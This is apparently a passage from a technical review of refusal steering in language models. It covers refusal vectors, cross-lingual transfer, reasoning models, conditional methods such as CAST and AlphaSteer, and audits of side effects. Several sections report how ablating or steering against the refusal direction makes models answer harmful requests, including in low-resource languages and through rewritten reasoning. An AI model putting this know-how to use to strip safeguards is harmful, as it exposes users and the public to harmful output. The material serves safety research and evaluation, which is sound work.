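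Even the activation at the last token of a prompt carries irrelevant information, such as the topic of the question. Ye and colleagues removed it by running the same final question without the instruction or examples that call for the behaviour, then subtracting the resulting activation. On Gemma, success was 0.86 with this method, compared with 0.60 with ordinary contrasting prompts.

These results suggest that the CAA vector and Wang and colleagues' answer-based vectors had little effect on written refusals because they come from text that already contains the answer, whereas the more effective refusal direction comes from just before the reply. The evidence is indirect, because refusal was only one of Ye and colleagues' 20 targets, and they produced it by instructing the model to decline everything rather than by giving it harmful requests.

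Researchers also differ in which tokens they add the vector to. Tan and colleagues added it only at the last token, Ye and colleagues only while the model generated its reply, and Cheng and colleagues at every token of the prompt and the reply. Joad and colleagues varied how often they added refusal directions built from sparse autoencoder features. Adding the direction at every token required a smaller multiplier than adding it at every second or third token, but the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal hardly changed. Two experiments with the same relative strength can therefore differ in the total amount of steering they apply.

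### How a refusal vector takes effect

Cheng and colleagues traced what happens after a refusal vector enters the residual stream. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B on the same prompts with and without the vector, and estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference in the next token. Then they let the vector act through only the most important connections and held all others at their unsteered values. The top 8% to 11% of connections recovered 85% of the effect, measured in logits. In Gemma, random sets of connections twice that size recovered less than 10%.

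The difference-in-means vector and two kinds of trained vector used nearly the same connections, even though their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. The sets of important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found for one vector worked for the others. This could explain why Joad and colleagues' 11 directions had such similar effects, though nobody has traced those directions in the same way.

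The vector works mainly by changing what attention heads copy from earlier tokens. Each head computes scores, which determine which tokens it draws on, and values, which determine what it copies from them. Cheng and colleagues froze each at its unsteered level while the model wrote its reply. Freezing the scores weakened steering by 8.8% on average, and freezing the values weakened it by 64%. Blocking the vector's direct effect on the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, weakened it by 45%.

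In their derivation, the prompt affects only the size of the vector's direct contribution through a given head, not its direction. This may partly explain why adding a refusal vector causes so much over-refusal, since the heads receive much the same push towards refusing on a harmless request as on a harmful one.

Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of the vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. However, they studied only the best layer for each model and traced only replies that steering had successfully changed, so their results don't explain why steering fails on other prompts or at other layers.

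### Choosing settings on validation data

Nearly all of these studies try many settings on a validation set and keep the best one, so the best setting's score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of layer and multiplier on 32 requests, and every combination has a true success rate of 50%. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will succeed on about two thirds of the validation requests but only about half of new ones.

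The calm vector is a small example of this. Its gain at layer 15 was 3.4 points averaged over three runs, but 2.3 points over ten. Ye and colleagues' main scores are each the best result over a grid of layers and strengths, and they warn that such scores may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve. To check their conclusions, they chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others. The gap between the best and worst sources in the table fell only slightly, from 22 to 20 points on Llama, 31 to 29 on Qwen and 31 to 28 on Gemma. The comparison between sources is therefore sound, although the best and worst sources' scores could both have dropped by similar amounts.

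Refusal vectors remain effective on requests that were not used to choose the layer and token position. Cheng and colleagues chose both for each model using 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation requests, then measured the effect on two other collections of harmful requests. A classifier rated 80% to 85% of the steered replies as unsafe on one collection and 85% to 89% on the other, compared with at most 4% without steering. This difference is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of layer and position.

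But testing on separate requests corrects only for luck in choosing the settings. It doesn't show how well the vector works on a different task. The best token position also differed in each of Cheng and colleagues' three models, so a new model requires a new search. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* that vectors built from contrasting inputs were reliably effective only in contexts like those they came from. A developer who tunes a vector on short, direct requests could measure its success rate on them accurately and still know little about how it will behave in a long conversation.

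## Tests under changed prompts, languages and reasoning

Researchers usually compute a refusal vector from short English requests and test it on similar ones. Even changing the text around a request can weaken steering. Tan and colleagues' vectors became less effective under different prompts, and Llama 2's default system prompt restored many of the refusals that ablation had removed. Switching to another language, or to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, is a larger change.

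### From English to other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the requests that Arditi and colleagues had used and translated them into 13 other languages. They tested 572 harmful requests per language, translated the replies back into English and used a classifier to label whether the model had complied. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2% of the requests in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba.

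Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in every language in which the models normally refused. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in three model families. Adding a direction cut compliance to almost nothing in most languages. But in Yoruba, adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered compliance only from 58% to 28%.

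The directions are interchangeable because they are nearly parallel. Wang and colleagues suggest that models still refuse less outside English because harmful and harmless requests lie closer together there. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 1.5 along the shared direction, and harmful requests average 4 in English but 2 in Korean. Many more Korean requests will fall below the threshold. However, in Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German on their measure of separation (0.32 against 0.22). The model still refused nearly all harmful requests in German and few in Yoruba, so poor separation is at most part of the explanation.

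Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered in each language.

| Direction ablated | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
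| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The high figures in the last two columns are misleading, because the unsteered model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the rise in compliance by the largest rise possible:

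Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

For the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, this gives (0.895 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or 0.13. The Bashkir direction scores −1.30 in Bashkir because ablating it made the model comply less.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably control refusal in any of the four languages. That seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, or 63% of the possible rise. The two directions likely transfer less well because the model rarely refuses in Bashkir and Tajik, so comparing harmful and harmless requests picks up little refusal. Machine translation errors may also contribute, especially in Bashkir, where Ivanova was least able to check the translation.

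*Minionese* (July 2026) supports the idea of one shared direction, though not for every language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra read activations in three models across 18 languages, without steering. In each model, they fitted five perpendicular directions and measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests along each. On Qwen, the gap along the first direction was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. The other four directions had gaps near zero or negative outside English. In the languages with the least training text, including Yoruba and Zulu, even the first direction had almost no gap.

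Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found something similar in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language and measured how much of it lay along the English refusal direction. The amount was less than 10% of the English value in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% in the other, Swahili in Llama.

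These measurements show how strongly a request activates the refusal direction by itself, but not whether adding the direction works. In Ivanova's experiments, adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. But if harmful and harmless requests in a language activate the direction about equally, adding it should increase refusals of both. Ifebi and colleagues therefore argue that such languages need a fix at the stage where the model detects harm.

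*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) describes a method that adds the English refusal direction only as far as needed to reach a set level. In Igala, a Nigerian language, the method raised Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful requests by 81 percentage points, but the model also refused all 50 harmless requests. Mistral 7B's refusals of harmful requests rose by 75 points, and it refused only 6% of harmless ones. However, a manual check found that most "refusals" from the smaller models were remarks about not understanding the language, which weakens the Mistral result.

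Faruna also reports that the English direction backfires in Arabic, contrary to Wang and colleagues' findings. But even before steering, Qwen2.5 7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests in Faruna's tests and about 84% in Wang and colleagues'. One of Faruna's results is also impossible, because it adds 21 points to an Arabic refusal rate of 90%. The evidence that Arabic is an exception is therefore weak.

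### Steering a model that reasons first

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, and then use it as input when writing the answer. A steering vector can change the answer directly or by changing the reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the unsteered model refused. They computed refusal vectors at the end of the request and at the end of the reasoning.

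| Reasoning before the answer | Vector used while answering | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0 |
| Original | From the end of the request | 39 |
| Original | From the end of the reasoning | 43 |
| None | From the end of the request | 70 |
| Rewritten under steering | From the end of the request | 94 |
| Rewritten under steering | None | 48 |

The position made little difference, since chance could easily explain the gap between 39 and 43 out of 100. The reasoning mattered much more. Yang and colleagues explain that both the activations and the written reasoning carry the refusal. When the original reasoning stays in place, it partly restores the signal that steering removes. New reasoning that the model writes under steering favours compliance, and it keeps about half of its effect after the steering stops.

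The 94% and 48% figures support this explanation better than the 70% does. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the unsteered model complies without reasoning, so part of the rise from 39% to 70% may come from removing the reasoning alone. They noticed that the original reasoning often contained ethical objections missing from the steered reasoning, but didn't test whether those objections cause the refusals. All the results come from one model, and each steered figure is the best across the layers they tried.

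In other models, reasoning can work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track the refusal signal through the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the signal dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, and cutting the reasoning short made them refuse more often. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. By contrast, forcing DeepSeek-R1-70B to skip its reasoning produced only 3 refusals in 100 queries, even though skipped reasoning and refusal often occur together in that model, according to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025).

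### Refusals on political topics

Skipped reasoning is especially common on politically sensitive questions. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) tested three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese government. The models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of these prompts, compared with 2% to 5% of harmful prompts. In about half of those politically sensitive cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase and often followed the government's position. A separate vector, computed from whether the model skipped its reasoning, could make skipping more or less likely.

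Phrase matching can't detect this kind of evasion, so García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, used a judge model in their experiments on Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking. The judge counts deflection, omission and government-aligned narratives as refusals. For each prompt, it labels five answers z, with 1 for a refusal and −1 otherwise, and the score is their weighted average:

c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅z₅

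The weights add up to 1 and are larger for answers to which the model assigns a higher probability. With equal weights, four refusals and one real answer give a score of 0.6, and any score above zero counts as a refusal. According to the paper, the five answers came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If so, the answers would be nearly identical and the score would be nearly binary.

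The researchers steered models away from refusing political questions and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. The table shows refusal rates before and after steering with the researchers' preferred method.

| Model | Political questions (%) | Harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B, reasoning | 92.4 → 23.8 | 99 → 99 |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.5 → 34.7 | 98 → 78 |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89.1 → 32.7 | 99 → 55 |

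García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the larger model separates different kinds of refusal, while the smaller ones merge them. But whether a large model keeps its safeguards also depends on the vector. With seven other vectors, the 80B model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell to between 81% and 92%.

Adding refusal was less selective. Reversing the vector raised the 80B model's refusals on world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect. When García-Ferrero and colleagues pushed political refusals towards 100%, the model refused most general prompts too.

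They also report that the refusal signal is spread over many dimensions, which they say complicates Arditi and colleagues' finding of a single direction. Their evidence is that the ten largest numbers in their steering vector make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude. But this describes the coordinates of one vector, and a vector with many nonzero coordinates, such as (1,1,1,1), still points in a single direction. To show that refusal has several dimensions, they would have to find other directions that also control it, as Wollschläger and colleagues did.

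### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

García-Ferrero and colleagues' judge is given only the final answer, so the 99% refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't rule out harmful material in the reasoning. Such material can appear even without steering. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the model's reasoning describes ways to break into an email account before the model refuses in its answer. Anyone with access to the reasoning, or a log of it, can read that content.

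In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored the reasoning and the answers of 15 reasoning models separately. Two judge models rated each part from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, and a part counted as unsafe if its average rating on any principle reached 4. Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer is called a "leak", and safe reasoning before an unsafe answer is called an "escape". In all 15 models, the reasoning was more harmful on average than the answer, but by less than 0.03 points.

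They then steered three smaller models towards safety, using a separate vector for each principle and applying it only when the activations looked unsafe on that principle. One test set of about 2,000 prompts came from the same sources as the vectors, and another came from new sources. The table gives the number of unsafe outputs before and after steering.

| Model and prompts | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers |
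|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B, same sources | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B, new sources | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B, same sources | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B, new sources | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo 7B, same sources | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| MiMo 7B, new sources | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

The vectors worked about as well on new sources as on familiar ones, or better. Steering also changed the reasoning and the answers by different amounts. For MiMo on familiar sources, unsafe reasoning fell by 77% but unsafe answers fell by only 24%. At most 54 of the 161 remaining unsafe answers followed unsafe reasoning, so at least 107 followed safe reasoning. Scoring only the reasoning or only the answers would therefore have given a misleading picture of how much the other improved.

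Judges may be less accurate on reasoning, which can mention a dangerous idea in order to reject it. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 safety classifiers, and most did worse on reasoning than on prompts or answers, although for one of them the gap between reasoning and answers was only about two points. Li and colleagues found that, on 80 samples, their judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

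## Attempts to add refusal for harmful requests only

A developer who wants a model to refuse more harmful requests can add a refusal vector on every request, but this also makes the model refuse more harmless ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, measured this effect in seven chat models with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters. On average, adding the vector raised refusals from 44% to 93% on harmful requests and from 2% to 85% on harmless ones. Joad and colleagues' 11 refusal directions also raised both rates.

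A constant shift doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones because it leaves the differences between them unchanged. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's position s along the refusal direction is above a threshold t. Adding a vector that raises every position by k has the same effect as lowering the threshold to t − k. If t is 3, with harmful requests at 2 and 4 and harmless ones at 0 and 2.5, the unsteered model refuses only the request at 4. Any shift large enough to make it refuse the harmful request at 2 also makes it refuse the harmless one at 2.5. Refusal in real models depends on more than one number, so a small shift can be somewhat selective, but a large one outweighs the other factors.

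The remedies make the size of the push depend on the request:

x′ = x + λ g(x) r

Here g(x) is a number computed from the activation to detect harmful requests. It should be near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones.

### CAST

Lee and colleagues' method, conditional activation steering (CAST), sets g to either 0 or 1. It uses a second vector, the condition vector, which they compute by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Once, while the model reads the prompt, CAST projects the activation onto the condition vector and computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection. If the similarity is above a threshold, CAST adds the refusal vector throughout the reply. If it is below, CAST adds nothing. For example, if the activation is (3,4) and the condition vector lies along the first axis, the projection is (3,0) and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6,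 so CAST would add the refusal vector at a threshold of 0.5.

A search over layers and thresholds finds the combination that best separates harmful from harmless training requests. At some layers, harmful requests have lower similarity than harmless ones, so the search also determines whether steering applies above or below the threshold.

The table gives the refusal rate on 450 harmful requests and then the over-refusal rate on 500 harmless ones, in per cent.

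| Model | No steering | Vector always added | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 / 0 | 100 / 96 | 91 / 2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46 / 1 | 77 / 46 | 70 / 2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19 / 1 | 98 / 92 | 83 / 2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 / 3 | 84 / 81 | 87 / 3 |
| Average of all seven | 44 / 2 | 93 / 85 | 84 / 4 |

On average, CAST kept 82% of the refusals that the vector added on harmful requests and only 2% of those it added on harmless ones. In the largest Qwen model, CAST produced more refusals of harmful requests than constant steering did, so the vector must have stopped that model from refusing some requests it would otherwise have refused.

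This test was easy for the detector because the harmless test requests came from Alpaca, the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless training requests, and few of them resemble harmful requests in topic or wording.

CAST can also apply narrower rules. Lee and colleagues made models refuse a single topic, such as legal opinions. They also reversed the condition so that a model would answer on one topic and refuse everything else. The reversed rule worked better for topics far from the others in meaning. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more effectively than one restricted to legal opinions.

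### AdaSteer and AlphaSteer

AdaSteer, a 2025 method, replaces the on-off switch with a multiplier that varies continuously. The version that Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built for their comparison of steering methods in *PatchBench* uses two directions. The rejection direction is the average activation on harmful requests that the model refuses minus the average on those it answers. The harmfulness direction contrasts harmless and harmful requests that the model answers.

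AdaSteer measures a request's position p along each direction and uses the line λ = wp + b to set the multiplier, within fixed limits. If w is −0.5 and b is 2, a request at position 0 gets a multiplier of 2 and one at position 3 gets 0.5. Canesse and colleagues fitted the line for rejection to the least steering that made the model refuse each harmful request, and the line for harmfulness to the least opposing steering that restored its answers to harmless requests.

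The opposing push uses only the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction. Both pushes act along the same line, so the harmfulness direction affects only how far the activation moves.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, learn a matrix Δ that computes the added vector from the activation:

x′ = x + λΔx

AlphaSteer multiplies each activation x by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result, Δx, to the activation. Δx should be zero for harmless requests and equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. To make it zero for harmless requests, AlphaSteer finds the directions in which harmless activations have no component, called the null space, and lets Δ respond only to those. It then fits Δ by least squares, with a penalty on large entries, so that Δx is as close to r as possible for harmful requests.

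In a two-dimensional example, suppose all harmless training activations lie on the first axis, a typical harmful one is (1,2), and r is (4,0). The null space is the second axis, so Δ can depend only on an activation's second coordinate. The map that sends (a,b) to (2b,0) meets both requirements because it sends every harmless training activation to (0,0) and the typical harmful one to r.

| Request | Activation | Vector added |
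|---|---|---|
| Typical harmless | (3,0) | (0,0) |
| Typical harmful | (1,2) | (4,0) |
| Harmless, unlike the training examples | (3,0.5) | (1,0) |
| Harmful, but disguised | (1,1) | (2,0) |

The last two rows show where the method can fail. A harmless request gets a push if it differs from the harmless examples in a direction that Δ responds to, and a disguised harmful request may get too small a push. The guarantee is also only approximate in practice, because with many harmless examples there may be no direction in which all their activations are exactly zero. Canesse and colleagues therefore used the directions in which harmless activations were smallest.

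AlphaSteer uses a matrix, Δ, but it is similar to the other two methods. Every harmful activation has the same target r, so the fitted Δ can output only multiples of r. In the example, it adds r times b/2. AlphaSteer therefore adds a fixed refusal vector scaled by the output of a linear detector. All three methods push along a refusal direction and differ mainly in how they compute g.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

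Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench to test whether such methods can correct a model's mistakes without blocking similar harmless requests. They collected 50 harmful requests that each of eight models had answered. For each request, they used a language model to write 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless prompts, five that kept the request's structure and five that reused its key words. The refusal classifier agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of the 202 replies checked.

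They compared the methods on four of the models. Each pair of figures gives the percentages of harmful requests and harmless neighbours refused, in that order. The last column gives the average change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40 / 1 | 32 / 1 | 31 / 3 | 18 / 1 | |
| Vector always added | 96 / 33 | 90 / 37 | 88 / 52 | 87 / 72 | −16.5 |
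| CAST | 83 / 18 | 68 / 9 | 82 / 29 | 59 / 23 | −1.3 |
| AdaSteer | 88 / 16 | 77 / 4 | 89 / 35 | 88 / 13 | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 93 / 6 | 73 / 4 | 88 / 26 | 66 / 5 | −7.0 |

CAST used the same vector and multiplier as constant steering here, so the gap between those two rows comes from the detector. On average, CAST kept 70% of the refusals that constant steering added on harmful requests and 39% of those it added on harmless ones, compared with 82% and 2% in Lee and colleagues' tests. Their tests used different models, but the most likely reason CAST did worse here is that these harmless prompts look like harmful ones.

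AlphaSteer had the lowest over-refusal on average, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by about ten points on both Mistral and Gemma. Its map evidently didn't send the activations for exam questions close enough to zero, even though harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones were mostly unaffected. On Llama, the harmless prompts it refused were mainly those that shared the structure of a harmful request rather than only its vocabulary.

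Canesse and colleagues also tested Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters in total and one of the few models above 100 billion with refusal-steering results. The methods ranked differently on this model. With AlphaSteer, it refused 80% of harmful requests, the highest rate, but also 25% of the harmless neighbours. With constant steering, it refused 62.5% of harmful requests and 5.5% of harmless neighbours, compared with 44.6% and 5.4% with CAST. CAST's detector therefore reduced refusals of harmful requests by about 18 points and refusals of harmless neighbours by only 0.1 points.

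These methods can also make models much worse at maths. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. CAST reduced accuracy from 74.6% to 0.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% on Qwen2.5 7B, because its detector classified many maths problems as harmful. AdaSteer reduced Llama's accuracy only slightly, to 71.8%, but reduced Qwen's to 7.4%.

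These results may differ from CAST's small losses on MMLU, which never exceeded 3.5 points, because a detector fitted to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions isn't fitted to put maths problems on either side of its threshold. Which side they fall on depends on the model, the layer and the data used to choose the threshold. Canesse and colleagues chose their threshold on a validation set that included harmless neighbours, which may have helped.

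A detector can also miss too many requests that need steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tested CAST on reducing toxic text and found that it often didn't steer at all, especially in Gemma 2 2B. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because it has no effect when g is 0.

### Steering a refusal feature in Phi-3

Another approach is to steer with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Joad and colleagues used to break activations down into features. Researchers hope a feature will represent one concept more cleanly than a difference in means does. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They listed the features that were active while the model refused a single harmful request, raised each one in turn,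 and chose the one that increased refusal the most.

To steer, they fixed this feature at a high value c for every request. If the feature's natural value is z and its direction is d, this gives:

x′ = x + (c − z)d

The push is largest when the feature is inactive, so harmless requests typically receive a larger push than harmful ones, which is the opposite of what selective refusal requires.

| Setting (all figures in %) | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
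|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Feature fixed at 12, flagged prompts only | 85.9 | 9.1 | 66.2 | 84.7 |

Fixing the feature at 12 also reduced the success rate of attacks spread over several turns from 56% to 33%. The system prompt reduced it to 29% with almost no loss of general ability, but was much less effective on single requests.

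O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy. On MMLU, the model instead chose option C far too often. Raising an unrelated feature, which made the model talk about philosophy, could reduce accuracy even more, so the damage seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value rather than from refusal itself. The researchers found a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 60% to 80% while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

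Another approach was to multiply the feature's natural value instead of setting it to a constant, which would leave a request unaffected if the feature were inactive. This relied on the feature to detect harmful requests, and it failed. Multiplying by 250 raised refusals of safe prompts on XSTest from 22% to 56% and left refusals of unsafe prompts roughly unchanged. XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process, and these words probably activate the feature.

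O'Brien and colleagues got much better results by steering only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe (last row of the table). This kept 73% of the added refusals on unsafe prompts and avoided most of the over-refusal and loss of accuracy. The classifier has 7 billion parameters, more than Phi-3 Mini. It was built by the same team as this test set, so it may do less well on other prompts.

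### From refusal to an alternative

ALTSTEER, Kwon and colleagues' own method, changes how a model refuses. Its detector averages the cosine similarity between the activation and a refusal vector over all layers, and steering begins if the average is positive. The method then adds the refusal vector and an alternative vector, which is the difference between refusals that include an explanation and a safe alternative and refusals that include neither. Over a reply of up to 512 tokens, the refusal vector weakens and the alternative vector strengthens. At token i, the method multiplies the refusal vector's starting strength by 1 − √(i/512) and the alternative vector's by 1 + √(i/512), so at token 128 the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5.

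With ALTSTEER, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmful requests that offered an explanation or alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. The refusal rate, which ranged from 74% to 96% across the four test sets, stayed within about a point of the unsteered model's on each. This is consistent with the detector's design, since it responds to requests that the model already tends to refuse. An attack that suppresses the refusal direction, as the adversarial suffix did in Arditi and colleagues' experiment, would probably also prevent ALTSTEER from steering.

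Steering hardly changed general ability. GSM8K accuracy was 74.3% on Llama and 83.2% on Qwen2.5 7B, both within half a point of the unsteered models. The over-refusal rate on XSTest stayed at 6.4% on Llama and rose from 3.2% to 4.8% on Qwen. Qwen already offered alternatives in about 90% of its replies, so it gained almost nothing from steering.

The longer replies were also more often harmful. On Llama, the share of alternatives that contained harmful or enabling information rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Alternatives also became three times as common, so the ones containing such information rose from about 2% of all replies to 13%. This is a serious drawback for a safety method, and the refusal rate does not reflect it because that rate stayed the same.

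Kwon and colleagues also tested a method that needs no vector. It uses a simple rule to detect short refusals, then prompts the model to rewrite them more helpfully. On all four test sets, this method produced replies that both refused and offered an alternative at least as often as ALTSTEER did. On AdvBench, it did so for 89.8% of requests, compared with 79.0% for ALTSTEER. It required an average of 1.6 model runs per request instead of one.

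### Whether blocking would do as well

The vector makes the model refuse, but the ability to refuse only harmful requests comes almost entirely from the detector. The clearest evidence is from CAST and the gated Phi-3 experiment, where adding a detector to the same steering removed 61% to 98% of the extra over-refusal on average. This raises the question of why a developer would steer at all, when the system could return a stock refusal whenever the detector flags a request.

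None of these studies appears to test blocking flagged requests outright, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how it would compare with steering. With the same detector, blocking refuses every flagged request, whereas steering refuses only those on which the vector works. Blocking will therefore refuse at least as many harmful requests, but it will also refuse every harmless request that the detector flags by mistake.

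If the vector works equally well on flagged and unflagged requests, CAST's results for Danube imply that the detector flagged about 76% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Blocking flagged requests would then give 87% refusal and 3% over-refusal, compared with CAST's 70% and 2%. For Gemma on PatchBench's harder prompts, the same calculation gives 66% refusal and 32% over-refusal for blocking, and 59% and 23% for CAST. Blocking is clearly better when the detector is accurate and the vector is weak. When the detector makes many mistakes, steering still lets the model answer some of the harmless requests that were wrongly flagged, though neither result would satisfy a developer.

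When O'Brien and colleagues applied the vector to every prompt in the Phi-3 experiment, the model failed to refuse only 4% of unsafe prompts. When they steered only the prompts that a classifier flagged, it refused 85.9%, so blocking the flagged prompts instead could have raised the refusal rate to at most 89.9%. The remaining unsafe prompts got through because the classifier missed them, and anyone who can fool the classifier can get past both blocking and gated steering.

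Steering is easier to justify when a yes-or-no decision is too crude. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it on borderline prompts, where a classifier is uncertain, and AdaSteer and AlphaSteer can already apply partial steering to such prompts. To show that this is worthwhile, researchers would need to compare it with blocking at the same over-refusal rate.

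## Audits of side effects

Steering can have side effects besides over-refusal and lost accuracy. Suppressing refusal can change how a model judges moral questions or how much it flatters users. A vector made for something unrelated to safety, such as a reply format, can change how often the model refuses. Researchers have looked for both kinds of side effect by steering one behaviour and measuring others.

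### What else changes when refusal is removed

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, social behaviours such as sycophancy, and normative judgement (moral dilemmas and political views). In each experiment they steered a model to suppress refusal or to reduce either hallucination or bias, then measured what changed in the other areas.

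For a dataset with score y before steering and y′ after it, they define two measures:

effectiveness = average over the target's datasets of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √(average over all other datasets of (y′ − y)²)

In the refusal experiments, y is the attack success rate, because the aim was to make the model answer. If steering raises attack success from 4% to 52%, effectiveness is 0.48/0.96, or 0.5, which means steering has closed half the gap to full compliance. Suppose the score on one of three other datasets falls by 12 points and the other two stay the same. Entanglement is then about 0.07, higher than the average change of 0.04, because squaring gives more weight to large shifts. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement adds as much to entanglement as an equal decline.

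The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement when the target was refusal. The last two methods use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | no usable direction | 6.70 | 4.62 |
| Affine edit | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| CAA | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
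| Principal component of activations | −0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Principal component of paired differences | −0.73 | −0.29 | 0.31 |

Directional ablation and the affine edit closed more than half the gap on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma, every direction for plain ablation failed the researchers' filter, which rejects settings that change the model's next-token probabilities too much on everyday instructions.

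The three methods that add a vector barely suppressed refusal, probably because the multipliers were too small. Siu and colleagues scaled every direction to length one and tried multipliers no larger than 3. Joad and colleagues also used directions of length one, but they added refusal with far larger multipliers on Gemma and Qwen and with only 2.5 on Llama. CAA and the first principal-component method both did best on Llama, where a multiplier of 3 is substantial. The table is therefore weak evidence that ablation is the better method.

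Suppressing refusal changed results in every area except GPQA, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions. The most consistent damage was to social behaviours, as models became more sycophantic and tried harder to befriend the user. Accuracy on short moral dilemmas fell by up to 26%, depending on the model. Llama's moral judgement and its rejection of toxic statements about demographic groups both got much worse, while Qwen's hardly changed.

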